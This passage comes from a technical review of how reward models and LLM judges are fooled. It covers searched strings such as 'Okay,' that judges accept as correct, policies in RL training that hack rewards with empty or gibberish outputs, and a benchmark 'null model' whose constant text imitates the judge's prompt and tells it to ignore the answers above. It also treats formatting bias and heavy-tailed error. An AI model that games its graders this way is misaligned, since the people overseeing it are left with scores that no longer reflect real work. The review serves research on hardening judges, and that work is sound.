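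| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 7.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 87.7% | 82.8% | 89.1% | 57.4% |

The paper calls these methods ineffective, but they made LLaMA3-8B accept the strings less often on AIME and Qwen2.5-7B accept them more often on GSM8K. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, all four accepted the strings most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. Judges that solved the problems themselves would produce this pattern, because they would reach the reference answer more often on easy problems. But the two LLaMA judges did not follow the pattern when they gave direct verdicts, and LLaMA3-70B had its highest acceptance rate on AIME, so self-solving is at best part of the explanation.

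Voting cannot remove an error that recurs in most samples. If a judge accepts a string in 90 percent of independent samples, a majority of five accepts it 99 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent if the judge accepts it in 40 percent of samples. Zhao and colleagues tested voting and reasoning together, so we can't tell from their results what either does alone.

### Training a judge to reject openers

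Master-RM, the most robust judge in the first table, is a Qwen2.5 model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to reject empty openers. They started from 160,000 existing examples of questions, references, responses and verdicts. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labeled it NO. A typical first sentence only describes what the solution needs to find. None of the ten test strings was in the training data, so memorization doesn't explain the low rates.

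The 20,000 new examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples, already accepted the strings at an average rate of only 1.1 percent, against 12.6 percent for the model without fine-tuning. Some of that drop may come from the prompt, since Multi-sub RM and Master-RM use a different one from the general-purpose judges. Adding the new examples reduced the average rate to 0.1 percent. They made a bigger difference to the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. Master-RM-7B agreed with human verdicts about as well as Multi-sub RM did, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

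### Searching for universal strings

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) had already found universal strings for judges that give ratings. Their judge was FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model that rated machine-written summaries and dialogue replies from 1 to 5. They tried adding each word from an English word list to the end of a few dozen texts, kept the word that raised the average rating most, and repeated the process. Four words raised the average overall rating from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue replies.

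The phrases also raised ratings from Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, though less reliably. They barely worked when FlanT5-xl compared two texts instead of rating one: the largest gain in the average chance of being preferred was from 50 to 57 percent. (Some constant answers do win pairwise benchmarks, however.)

Raina and colleagues proposed detecting such phrases by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. They tested the detector on a set of texts, half of which contained a phrase. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from about 0.7 to 0.8. Flagging every text would have scored 0.67, so for some phrases the detector did only slightly better than that.

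Probable strings are harder to detect this way, and a policy is more likely to write them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) describes a search for such strings that uses no gradients and no list of known attacks.

A yes-or-no judge gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Only two of them matter for the verdict:

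F = z_No − z_Yes

The judge answers "No" when F is positive and "Yes" when F is negative. If z_No is 21 and z_Yes is 19, F is 2 and "No" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "Yes". A string then has to lower F by more than 2 to change the verdict to "Yes".

Both logits and F are linear functions of the network's final internal state, so a judge has much the same structure as a reward model with score −F. Unlike with a reward model, training uses only the sign of F, so a string that lowers F to −20 gets the same reward as one that lowers it to −0.1.

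The search works as follows:

1. Give the model a question and a cue that a solution follows, and take the 300 most probable next tokens.
2. Extend these tokens and keep the 200 most probable two-token strings. Continue up to seven tokens, keeping fewer strings at each length, for a total of 690 candidates.
3. Put each candidate in the judge's full prompt as the entire response, and keep those that make F negative.
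4. Repeat for 50 questions and rank the strings by how many questions they work on.

This takes 30 to 40 minutes per judge and dataset on one A100 chip. The best strings have perplexities between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings from GCG, the gradient search. A three-token string with a perplexity of 100 has a probability of one in a million (13.8 nats). At a perplexity of a million, the probability is one in 10¹⁸ (41 nats), so a policy would practically never write the string by chance. These probabilities assume that the string comes after a cue that a solution follows, which an ordinary policy does not get.

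Some strings contain control tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat, and others are ordinary text. Qwen3-30B accepted the single word "Okay," with its comma as a correct answer to 50 to 87 percent of the questions, depending on the dataset. Filtering out strings that contain a control token, a role name or a word such as "answer" or "yes" would protect Omni-Judge much more than Qwen3-30B. When Li and colleagues discarded these strings, the share of questions on which the judge was fooled fell from 30.4 to 1.4 percent for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3 to 94.5 percent for Qwen3-30B.

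Li and colleagues also report that strings found using a small Llama model raise the scores given by LMUnit-70B, which rates responses from 1 to 5. The share of poor responses that scored 4 or higher rose from 37.7 to 80.9 percent. These figures look unreliable. The paper reports using 100 responses, so every rate for a single string should be a whole percentage. Instead, the rate for each string length equals 20 divided by the number of strings of that length (20/27, or 74.1 percent, for two tokens).

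### Any of 936 strings

The paper's main result is a false positive rate above 90 percent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, covering six general-purpose judges. In this "any of K" rate, a question counts as a false positive if at least one string in a large set gets a "yes". The set for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH has 936 strings.

Such a rate can be close to 100 percent even if every string is weak. If each string works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K strings works is

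1 − (1 − p)^K

If a judge accepts each of 936 strings independently with probability 0.01, the chance that it accepts at least one is 99.99 percent, but a policy that always used the same string would succeed only 1 percent of the time.

The actual strings are far stronger than that and are not independent. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, starting with the strings that worked on the most questions during the search.

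| Number of strings | Questions with at least one "yes" | If independent, at 32.7% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 98.1% |
| 70 | 71.0% | over 99.99% |
| 936 | 99.85% | over 99.99% |

The rate levels off because the top strings mostly work on the same questions. The other 866 strings raise it from 71 to 99.85 percent, but they could do this even if each one rarely worked. If they were independent, each would need to work on only 0.6 percent of the questions that the top 70 missed.

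Li and colleagues compare their large sets with the ten handpicked strings of Zhao and colleagues, which give any-of-ten rates averaging 54 to 72 percent on three datasets and 96.5 percent on GSM8K. The comparison is uneven because the search by Li and colleagues finds many more than ten strings. On MATH with Llama-3.3-70B, the top ten strings from the search reach 61.5 percent, while the handpicked ten reach 68.0 percent.

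The rate for a single string is more relevant to training, because a policy can learn to write one string everywhere much more easily than it can learn which of 936 strings suits each question. Across 156,504 tests of individual strings, the median false positive rate was 30.3 percent, and a tenth of the tests had rates above 80.7 percent. These strings had already passed the search, so the median doesn't describe probable short strings in general.

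### Replacing an answer or adding to it

In all these tests, the string was the whole response, but Li and colleagues also appended strings, one at a time, to wrong answers. They made each wrong answer by putting the reference answer to a different question in a stock phrase such as "Final answer:". The rates are again for any of several hundred strings, averaged over four datasets.

| Judge | Any-of-K rate when appended |
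|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0% |

Without a string, the judges accepted 0 to 2 percent of these wrong answers. Most of the tests used only 50 questions per dataset, so the smaller differences are unreliable. Still, most judges are much harder to fool when the response contains a definite wrong answer. This suggests many false positives on bare strings occur because the string contains nothing that conflicts with the reference.

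Li and colleagues regard appending as the more realistic test, which is true for a person who wants a wrong exam answer to pass. But a policy in training writes the entire response and can leave the answer out, as Zhao and colleagues' policy did.

### Training against original and hardened judges

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned judges to reject their strings. They trained each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers labeled YES, and the other half, labeled NO, included the strings on their own, strings inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-30B's any-of-K rate from 98.3 to 0.4 percent for strings found on other model families. For strings from a new search with a different random seed, the rate after fine-tuning was 10.3 percent.

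Omni-Judge was harder to protect. Fine-tuning on its strings without balancing them by type barely changed the acceptance rate (30.4 percent before, 32.3 after), because a few types dominated the training set. Giving nine types equal weight reduced the rate to 10.0 percent. In smaller experiments, training on ten strings chosen to cover the nine types gave 4.0 percent, and training on the ten that worked most often gave 98.2 percent. Variety seems to matter, but the results are erratic, and a set of 50 strings chosen for variety gave 99.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run.

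They then trained policies from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, using either the original or the hardened Qwen3-30B as the judge. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards a response according to how it compares with other responses to the same question. They did ten runs for each combination of judge and dataset, and each run produced 8,000 responses.

| | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
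|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that collapsed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False positives per run, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| False positives per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Correct responses | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

A run counts as collapsed if it has at least 200 false positives, which is only 2.5 percent of the responses. The three collapsed runs on GSM8K had 236, 275 and 5,629 false positives, and only the last resembles the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw. A larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, also exploited the original judge on MATH, but its three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, too few to count as collapsed.

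With the original judge, 88 percent of the false positives were empty responses. The policy rarely used the strings from the search, although it produced some chat markers and assistant phrases. Hardening reduced the number of accepted empty responses from 11,594 to 74, so the fine-tuning also protected the judge against responses it did not cover.

Some responses may have shrunk for reasons that had little to do with the judge's errors. Li and colleagues describe one MATH run in which the policy wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps and empty strings from about step 170. If it kept writing empty strings until step 500, it wrote about 5,300 of them, yet the judge accepted only 200. GRPO can keep a policy in this state without rewarding it, because when all responses to a question are empty and get the same verdict, none is better than the others and the policy gets no signal to change. Two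 of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge also ended with very short responses. There is strong evidence that hardening the judge prevents false positives, but hardening doesn't prevent every kind of degeneration.

General-Verifier was a worse judge for training than its test results had suggested. In Li and colleagues' tests, none of their sets fooled it on more than 4 percent of questions. When they used it as the reward, all five training runs collapsed, and about half of the responses were false positives. The verifier writes out its reasoning, and when a response broke off without an answer, it supplied one itself and approved it.

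Results for the ten handpicked strings also conflict on this judge. Li and colleagues report that at least one of the ten worked no more than 0.02 percent of the time, while Zhao and colleagues found that a blank space alone worked on 66.8 percent of MATH problems. The two groups may have used different prompts or read the judge's verdicts differently. The training result is closer to Zhao and colleagues' finding.

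### Which strings a policy finds

A judge's errors do much more damage if a policy can trigger them at will. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes two experiments that show this. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. In the other, researchers planted a flaw in a rule-based checker so that it accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, from 85.6 percent without the flaw. The policy did not exploit a planted trigger that worked only half the time.

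A policy must also write a string before training can reinforce it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that 19 of 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell into any of 14 types of worthless answer, including lone symbols, opening phrases and bare claims of correctness. The model exploited none of these types in three 300-step training runs against a highly vulnerable judge.

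To study exploitation, Lyu and colleagues therefore made the strings more common. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with strings in place of some of them, and varied how often each string appeared. They then predicted which string the policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share that consist of the string × judge's false positive rate

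A string's exposure is the expected number of times per step that it earns a reward. With 256 responses per step, a string that makes up 1 percent of them and passes 80 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.0. One that makes up 4 percent and passes 40 percent of the time has an exposure of 4.1. The policy should therefore exploit the second string first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

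Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first string exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 and the highest false positive rate in only 6. Later in a run, the policy can switch to a string that the judge accepts more often, provided it still writes that string.

All 12 runs used hard problems. GRPO measures each reward against the average for the same question and divides by the standard deviation. With eight responses per question, an accepted response gets an advantage of

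√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of the eight that the judge accepts. At q = 0.2, typical of the hard problems, this is about 1.9. At q = 0.64, typical of the easy ones, it is 0.7. An accepted string is worth more when honest attempts usually fail.

These experiments used one small policy and strings that the researchers had planted, so they don't show how often a larger policy would find such strings on its own. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy did find one.

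### Judges released in 2026

Lyu and colleagues also tested two open-weight judges released in 2026 on 471 mathematics problems, using one fixed string for each of the 14 types. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of the problems and "True" on 0.4 percent, and never accepted the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially only an opening curly bracket, "{", but accepted it often enough to meet the researchers' requirement for a training test, which was a false positive rate of about 10 percent on at least one string.

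Both judges do far better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which accepted "{" on 69 percent of the same problems and "Thought process:" on 86 percent. Zhao and colleagues measured a much lower rate, 24 percent, for the same judge and "Thought process:" on MATH. The problems and prompts differed, so a false positive rate applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and comparisons across papers are unreliable.

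The improvement may come from better models or from developers training against the strings, most of which were public by mid-2025. Testing a fixed list cannot show which explanation is right, but a search for new strings on the 2026 judges could, because unpublished strings would work only if the underlying weakness remained.

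## Constant answers and formatting that raise scores

Some public benchmarks have no reference answers and use an LLM judge to compare the answers of different models. In 2024, a program that returned the same text to every instruction reached top scores on three such benchmarks. It won because its text confused the judge about which part of the prompt was the answer. Lists, bold type and extra length also raise the scores of ordinary answers, but by much less.

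### A null model on three benchmarks

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) called their program a null model in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. On AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500), the judge chooses between the tested model's answer and a reference model's. On MT-Bench (80), it rates each answer from 1 to 10. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 judged all three benchmarks. AlpacaEval's main result is a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

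| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten constant text | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Same text with a searched prefix | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |

The judge's prompt is one long text with headings, labels and a slot for each answer. The null model's answer imitates this layout. It contains text that appears to end its slot, an instruction to ignore the answers above, and a new comparison between two empty answers. This judge tends to pick the first of two identical answers, and the fake comparison is labeled so that this choice counts as a win for the null model.

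The prefix came from a random search that tried small changes and kept those that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. For AlpacaEval, the search used only ten instructions from a public dataset and none from the benchmark.

### An error of the grading pipeline

These win rates are weak evidence of what kind of answer GPT-4 prefers. Zheng and colleagues also tried constant texts that simply praised themselves, for example as accurate, relevant and complete. These texts are a fairer test of the judge's learned preferences, and GPT-4 passed it, choosing them less than 1 percent of the time on AlpacaEval. The benchmark's error was to paste untrusted text into the same prompt as the grading instructions. A reward model scores each response separately, so there is no written comparison to counterfeit. Many of the short strings that yes-or-no judges accept don't imitate anything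 in the prompt.

The distinction is less clear for two Llama 3 judges that Zheng and colleagues tested. The handwritten text had a length-controlled win rate of only 2.9 percent with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 0.4 percent with the 70-billion-parameter judge, but adding a searched prefix raised both to about 95 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were worse at following instructions and therefore less likely to obey the fake ones. Most of the success against these judges came from the search, so it may depend on the same weaknesses that gradient search exploits.

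AlpacaEval's correction for length raised the handwritten text's win rate from 59.5 to 76.8 percent. The text is short, and the correction adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers.

Keeping the exact wording of the judge's prompt secret and filtering by perplexity both failed as defenses. With the smaller Llama model as judge, a text optimized on reworded versions of the prompt still won 92.1 percent of comparisons under the original. A perplexity filter loose enough to accept all the reference model's answers also accepted the handwritten text.

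*Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024) is a request by the first author, under the username xszheng2020, to add the result to AlpacaEval's leaderboard. The maintainers merged it on October 23, 2024. This documented the weakness, but the request did not propose a new prompt or judge. The tests used judges from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show whether current judges would give the same text high scores. Rejecting answers that copy the prompt's layout would probably stop the handwritten version, though not every text a search could find.

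### Why formatting is harder to test than gibberish

Gibberish is almost always worthless, but formatting can be useful. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, so a reward model may be right to score it above the same recipe in one paragraph. To tell whether the model misjudges formatting, an experimenter needs to compare its scores for two responses that differ only in format with how much people prefer one over the other.

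*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example about the benefits of exercise. The plain answer reads "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood." The other answer gives the same three benefits as a numbered list. Suppose a reward model scores the plain answer 5.0 and the list 7.0 (these scores are invented). The error in that 2-point bonus depends on how many readers prefer the list. If 60 percent do, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the list's true value higher by ln(60/40), or 0.4 points, and the remaining 1.6 points are error. If 88 percent do, the true difference is about 2 points and the bonus contains almost no error. If only 30 percent do, the list is worse by 0.8 points and the error is 2.8 points.

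This calculation needs many readers. With 100 readers, a share of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which makes the calculated error uncertain by about 0.2 points. Three readers can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so their votes are useful only when averaged over many pairs.

It is also hard to change only the format of an answer. Even in the exercise example, "improved mood" became "Mood elevation" in the list. Changing only the length is harder, because a longer answer almost always has different content. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example, the lengthened answer adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol.

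*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by rewriting each response twice. One test measured whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. One review that started with a vowel was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, gives the correct effect of zero.

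Using this method, Reber and colleagues found that length affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from poor measurement. But the method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, which is doubtful for length because lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them.

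### Removing one kind of formatting at a time

Bold type can be removed without changing a word. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected responses from seven chat models, selected those with a particular feature and removed it. They made 200 pairs for each feature and counted how often the version with the feature won, with ties as half a win. (This is a different group from the one that trained a policy to write gibberish.)

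| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B (reward model) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

All five models favored bold type, but with emoji the result ranged from a near-certain win to a likely loss. The OffsetBias model is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases. It favors bold type less than FsfairX does, but it favors lists more.

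A win rate does not measure the size of a bonus. If a reward model gave every bold response an extra 0.01 points, the bold response would win 100 percent of these pairs, even though the bonus would hardly matter.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues treat 50 percent as the ideal, which assumes that formatting has no value. In one of their examples, GPT-4 ranked a solution to a trigonometry problem below another, but ranked it first once it had bold labels. Both solutions were correct, and the labels made the steps easier to find, so the change in ranking may not be an error.

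They also tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer bold text or lists. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed all responses with the feature being tested. A reward model trained on these preferred bold text 57.5 percent of the time. Adding about 500 pairs (0.7 percent of the data) that differed only in bold type, with the bold version always labeled as better, raised this to 88 percent. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 percent.

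The Bradley-Terry loss explains why so few pairs are enough. Since the two responses in an added pair have the same words, the reward model can fit the label only by giving bold type a bonus. No other pair contains bold type, so the rest of the data does nothing to reduce that bonus. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports an even stronger effect from a mixture of both kinds of pair (89.0 percent for bold and 92.5 percent for lists). But both figures also appear in *From Lists to Emojis* for a differently trained reward model, so they may not be an independent replication.

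### Matched pairs with human votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double-rewriting method to make 100 pairs for each of five features, including list structure and length. They collected three human votes on each pair and took the majority. They then scored the pairs with four reward models, all among the ten whose one-token scores Christian and colleagues had studied.

The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The direction of this preference is therefore not an error, and a reward model that met the 50 percent ideal would disagree with people. The bonus for structure could still be too large, since a reward model can agree with every majority vote and still exaggerate how strongly people prefer one version.

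(The paper's appendix prints the wrong instruction for removing structure, one that asks GPT-4o to remove flattery. This is probably a printing error, because people would hardly have shown such a strong preference if the versions had the same structure.)

With length, by contrast, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7 percent. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people more on length than on most other features. The published agreement rates imply that all three people voting on a pair agreed on only about 16 percent of the length pairs, compared with 42 percent of the structure pairs. The difference between 60.1 and 33.7 percent is still too large to be due to chance.

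### Formatting against correctness

Another way to find errors is to format a wrong answer better than a correct one. People's taste in formatting then matters much less, because the correct answer should still score higher. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, does this by presenting each right and wrong answer in three styles, which are short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the code for headings, lists and bold type. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often six reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored the right answer higher.

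| Reward model | Right answer has richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| QRM | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |

A coin would score 50 percent. When the wrong answer had the richer style, four of the six models did worse than that.

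The accuracies also suggest that, on these pairs, a richer style raises an answer's score roughly as much as being right does. If the right answer's lead over the wrong one follows a Gaussian, the Tulu model's accuracy of 73.8 percent with equal styles implies an average lead of 0.64 standard deviations. When the wrong answer has the richer style, accuracy is 33.9 percent and the average lead is −0.41, so style shifts the lead by about 1.05 standard deviations. The same calculation gives a shift of 0.76 when the right answer has the richer style. For the other five models, the estimates lie between about 0.35 and 0.85.

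Markdown accounts for only part of this bonus. Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal state into simpler features, to find ten features that respond to Markdown. Switching these off raised accuracy on the hardest pairs by 7.3 percentage points on average, about a quarter of the 28-point gap between those pairs and pairs with equal styles. Length and detail may explain much of the rest, since some of the hardest pairs contain a short correct answer and a detailed wrong one.

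### A small bonus on common text

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested newer reward models alongside LLM judges. They took pairs of responses that humans had compared and had a language model remove a feature from the better response and add it to the worse one. The table shows how often this turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Model | Length | Formatting |
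|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini (judge) | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (judge) | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4% | 50.2% |

The newer Skywork model is much less sensitive to formatting than the older one. Across all nine features that Zhou and colleagues tested on reward models, 288 of the newer model's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, so some of these changes are noise from the rewriting.

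Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than people, rejudged the rewritten pairs, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which it still agreed with the original human preference. This removed about 40 percent of the formatting and length pairs. In some of these, the changes may really have improved the worse response. In others, Gemini may have had the same bias as the models under test, in which case the filter removed some of the most effective examples.

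On the newer Skywork reward model, the rewriting reduced the better response's average lead only slightly, from 9.15 points to 8.54. This average covers all nine features, and formatting alone probably has a larger effect, since it changed more verdicts than most of the others. But on the same model, gibberish from a trained policy scored up to 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers.

A small bonus for formatting can matter more in ordinary training than a huge score on gibberish, because policies already write formatted text. In the ideal solution of RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β, a bonus of b points multiplies the odds of formatting by e^(b/β), if the rest of the score does not depend on format. If a policy formats 25 percent of its responses, the bonus is 0.6 points and β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 400 and the share of formatted responses rises to over 99 percent.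 The KL divergence from the original policy is then only about 1.3 nats, compared with about 1,340 nats for always writing the string that Kwa and colleagues found on Starling.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that policies trained with their biased reward models used more bold type and lists than before. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from a fixed set.

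### Corrections that go too far

Training a reward model to ignore formatting can make it undervalue formatting that people prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. This lowered the models' preference for the longer version by 15 points, bringing it closer to people's preference. For structure, however, it increased disagreement with people from 12.6 to 17.3 percent of pairs, because it weakened a preference that people shared. With only 100 pairs, that increase could be due to chance.

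Zhou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained a Llama-based reward model on similar examples, and the rewriting then overturned 9.3 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 31.2 percent under ordinary training. However, the new model was right on 83.7 percent of the rewritten pairs and only 77.2 percent of the originals. A reward model that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. The rewriting always adds these features to the worse response, so the higher accuracy suggests that the model had learned to penalize them. It would then underrate a good answer that was long or well formatted.

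## What an extreme score does and does not show about the error tail

These experiments do not show whether the error tail is heavy or light. Gibberish can outscore GPT-5's answers by 26 points, but this does not prove that the tail is heavy, and the roughly Gaussian scores of thousands of random strings do not prove that it is light. Even knowing the tail's shape would not be enough to predict harm, which also depends on how errors relate to true value.

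### The argument from search

The argument for a heavy tail has three steps:

1. A search found worthless text.
2. The text scores far above good answers, so the reward error on it is very large.
3. Very large errors exist only if the error distribution has a heavy tail.

Steps 1 and 2 hold for the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. Step 3 is false because a light-tailed distribution also contains very large values. They are extremely rare, but a search can find rare strings.

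Their own results show that even a light-tailed distribution can include extreme scores when there are enough strings. On the Llama version of the Skywork reward model, random strings of 2,048 tokens averaged −3.42, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points for a given prompt. The best gibberish averaged +43.78, about 74 standard deviations higher. If scores were Gaussian, a random string would score that high with a probability of about e^(−2,700). But there are about e^(24,100) strings of this length, so about e^(21,400) of them would still score above +43.78, and the highest would score around +137. The real scores need not follow a Gaussian that far out, but the best gibberish still scores below the maximum that a Gaussian would predict.

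Showing a heavy tail requires showing that such strings are more common than a light tail allows. The trained policy gives only a weak lower bound on how common they are. If its outputs are spread over roughly e^H strings, at least that many strings score highly. H would have to exceed 21,400 nats, or more than 10 nats per token, to rule out the Gaussian. Choosing tokens uniformly at random gives 11.8 nats per token, so a policy with any strong preferences between tokens would fall well short of 10.

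### The argument from random sampling

The argument for a light tail has four steps:

1. The scores of a large sample of random strings look Gaussian.
2. The score distribution therefore has a light tail.
3. Random strings are all about equally worthless, so the error has a light tail too.
4. A policy trained on this reward model is therefore safe from heavy-tailed error.

Step 3 is reasonable, but steps 2 and 4 are not. A sample of 30,000 strings reaches only about 10 nats into the tail. Suppose one random string in a billion belongs to a family with heavy-tailed scores. The whole distribution is then heavy-tailed, but the sample has only a 0.003 percent chance of containing one of those strings. A Gaussian shape in the bulk is also weak evidence about the tail. If a score is roughly the sum of many small contributions from different tokens, the central limit theorem makes typical scores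 look Gaussian, regardless of how the rarest strings score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a bound in *Whether or Where?* on how much such a hidden family can affect best-of-N. If two reward models differ only in how good their top-scoring fraction δ of responses is, the expected true values of their best-of-N choices differ by at most Nδ times the range of true values. For a family that makes up one in a billion responses and N = 1,000, that is a millionth of the range. The same bound means that no sample can guarantee good behavior when N is much larger than the sample size.

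Step 4 changes the reference distribution. A policy might begin one response in a thousand with a particular three-token phrase, a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Under uniformly random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, the same phrase has a surprisal of 35 nats. A flaw that depends on this phrase would be easy to find under the policy but far out in the tail under random tokens.

### What a heavy tail allows

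Kwa and colleagues proved that if a score has a heavy tail under the starting distribution, another distribution can have an average score as high as desired and a KL divergence from the starting distribution as small as desired. To construct one, they shift the scores so that their mean is zero and pick a high threshold t and a constant c. They then raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities of those scores the same, and scale down the other probabilities to compensate. The average rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the probability now lies above t.

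The KL divergence of the new distribution is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1 / F̄(t))

where F̄(t) is the original chance of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, F̄(t) is eventually larger than e^(−st) for every positive s, however small. The logarithm is then less than st, and the divergence is less than cs. Since s can be as small as desired, the divergence tends to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or more. A larger c gives a larger gain.

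The table applies this construction with c = 10 to two distributions from the first section.

| Distribution | Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before | After | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 2 (heavy) | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 20 | 0.08 nats |
| Pareto, exponent 2 (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 | 20 | 0.00015 nats |
| Exponential, mean 1 (light) | 1,000 | e^(−1,000) | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 nats |
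| Exponential, mean 1 (light) | 1,000,000 | e^(−1,000,000) | 0.00001 | 10 | 10.0 nats |

With the Pareto distribution, the same gain takes fewer nats when it comes from rarer, larger scores, whereas with the exponential each point of gain takes about one nat, however high the threshold.

A second theorem extends this to language models. A reward model scores only the finished text, and a policy can produce any distribution over finished texts if it gives each next token the right conditional probability. So some policy raises the probability of every text scoring above t by the same factor, with a divergence no larger than in the table.

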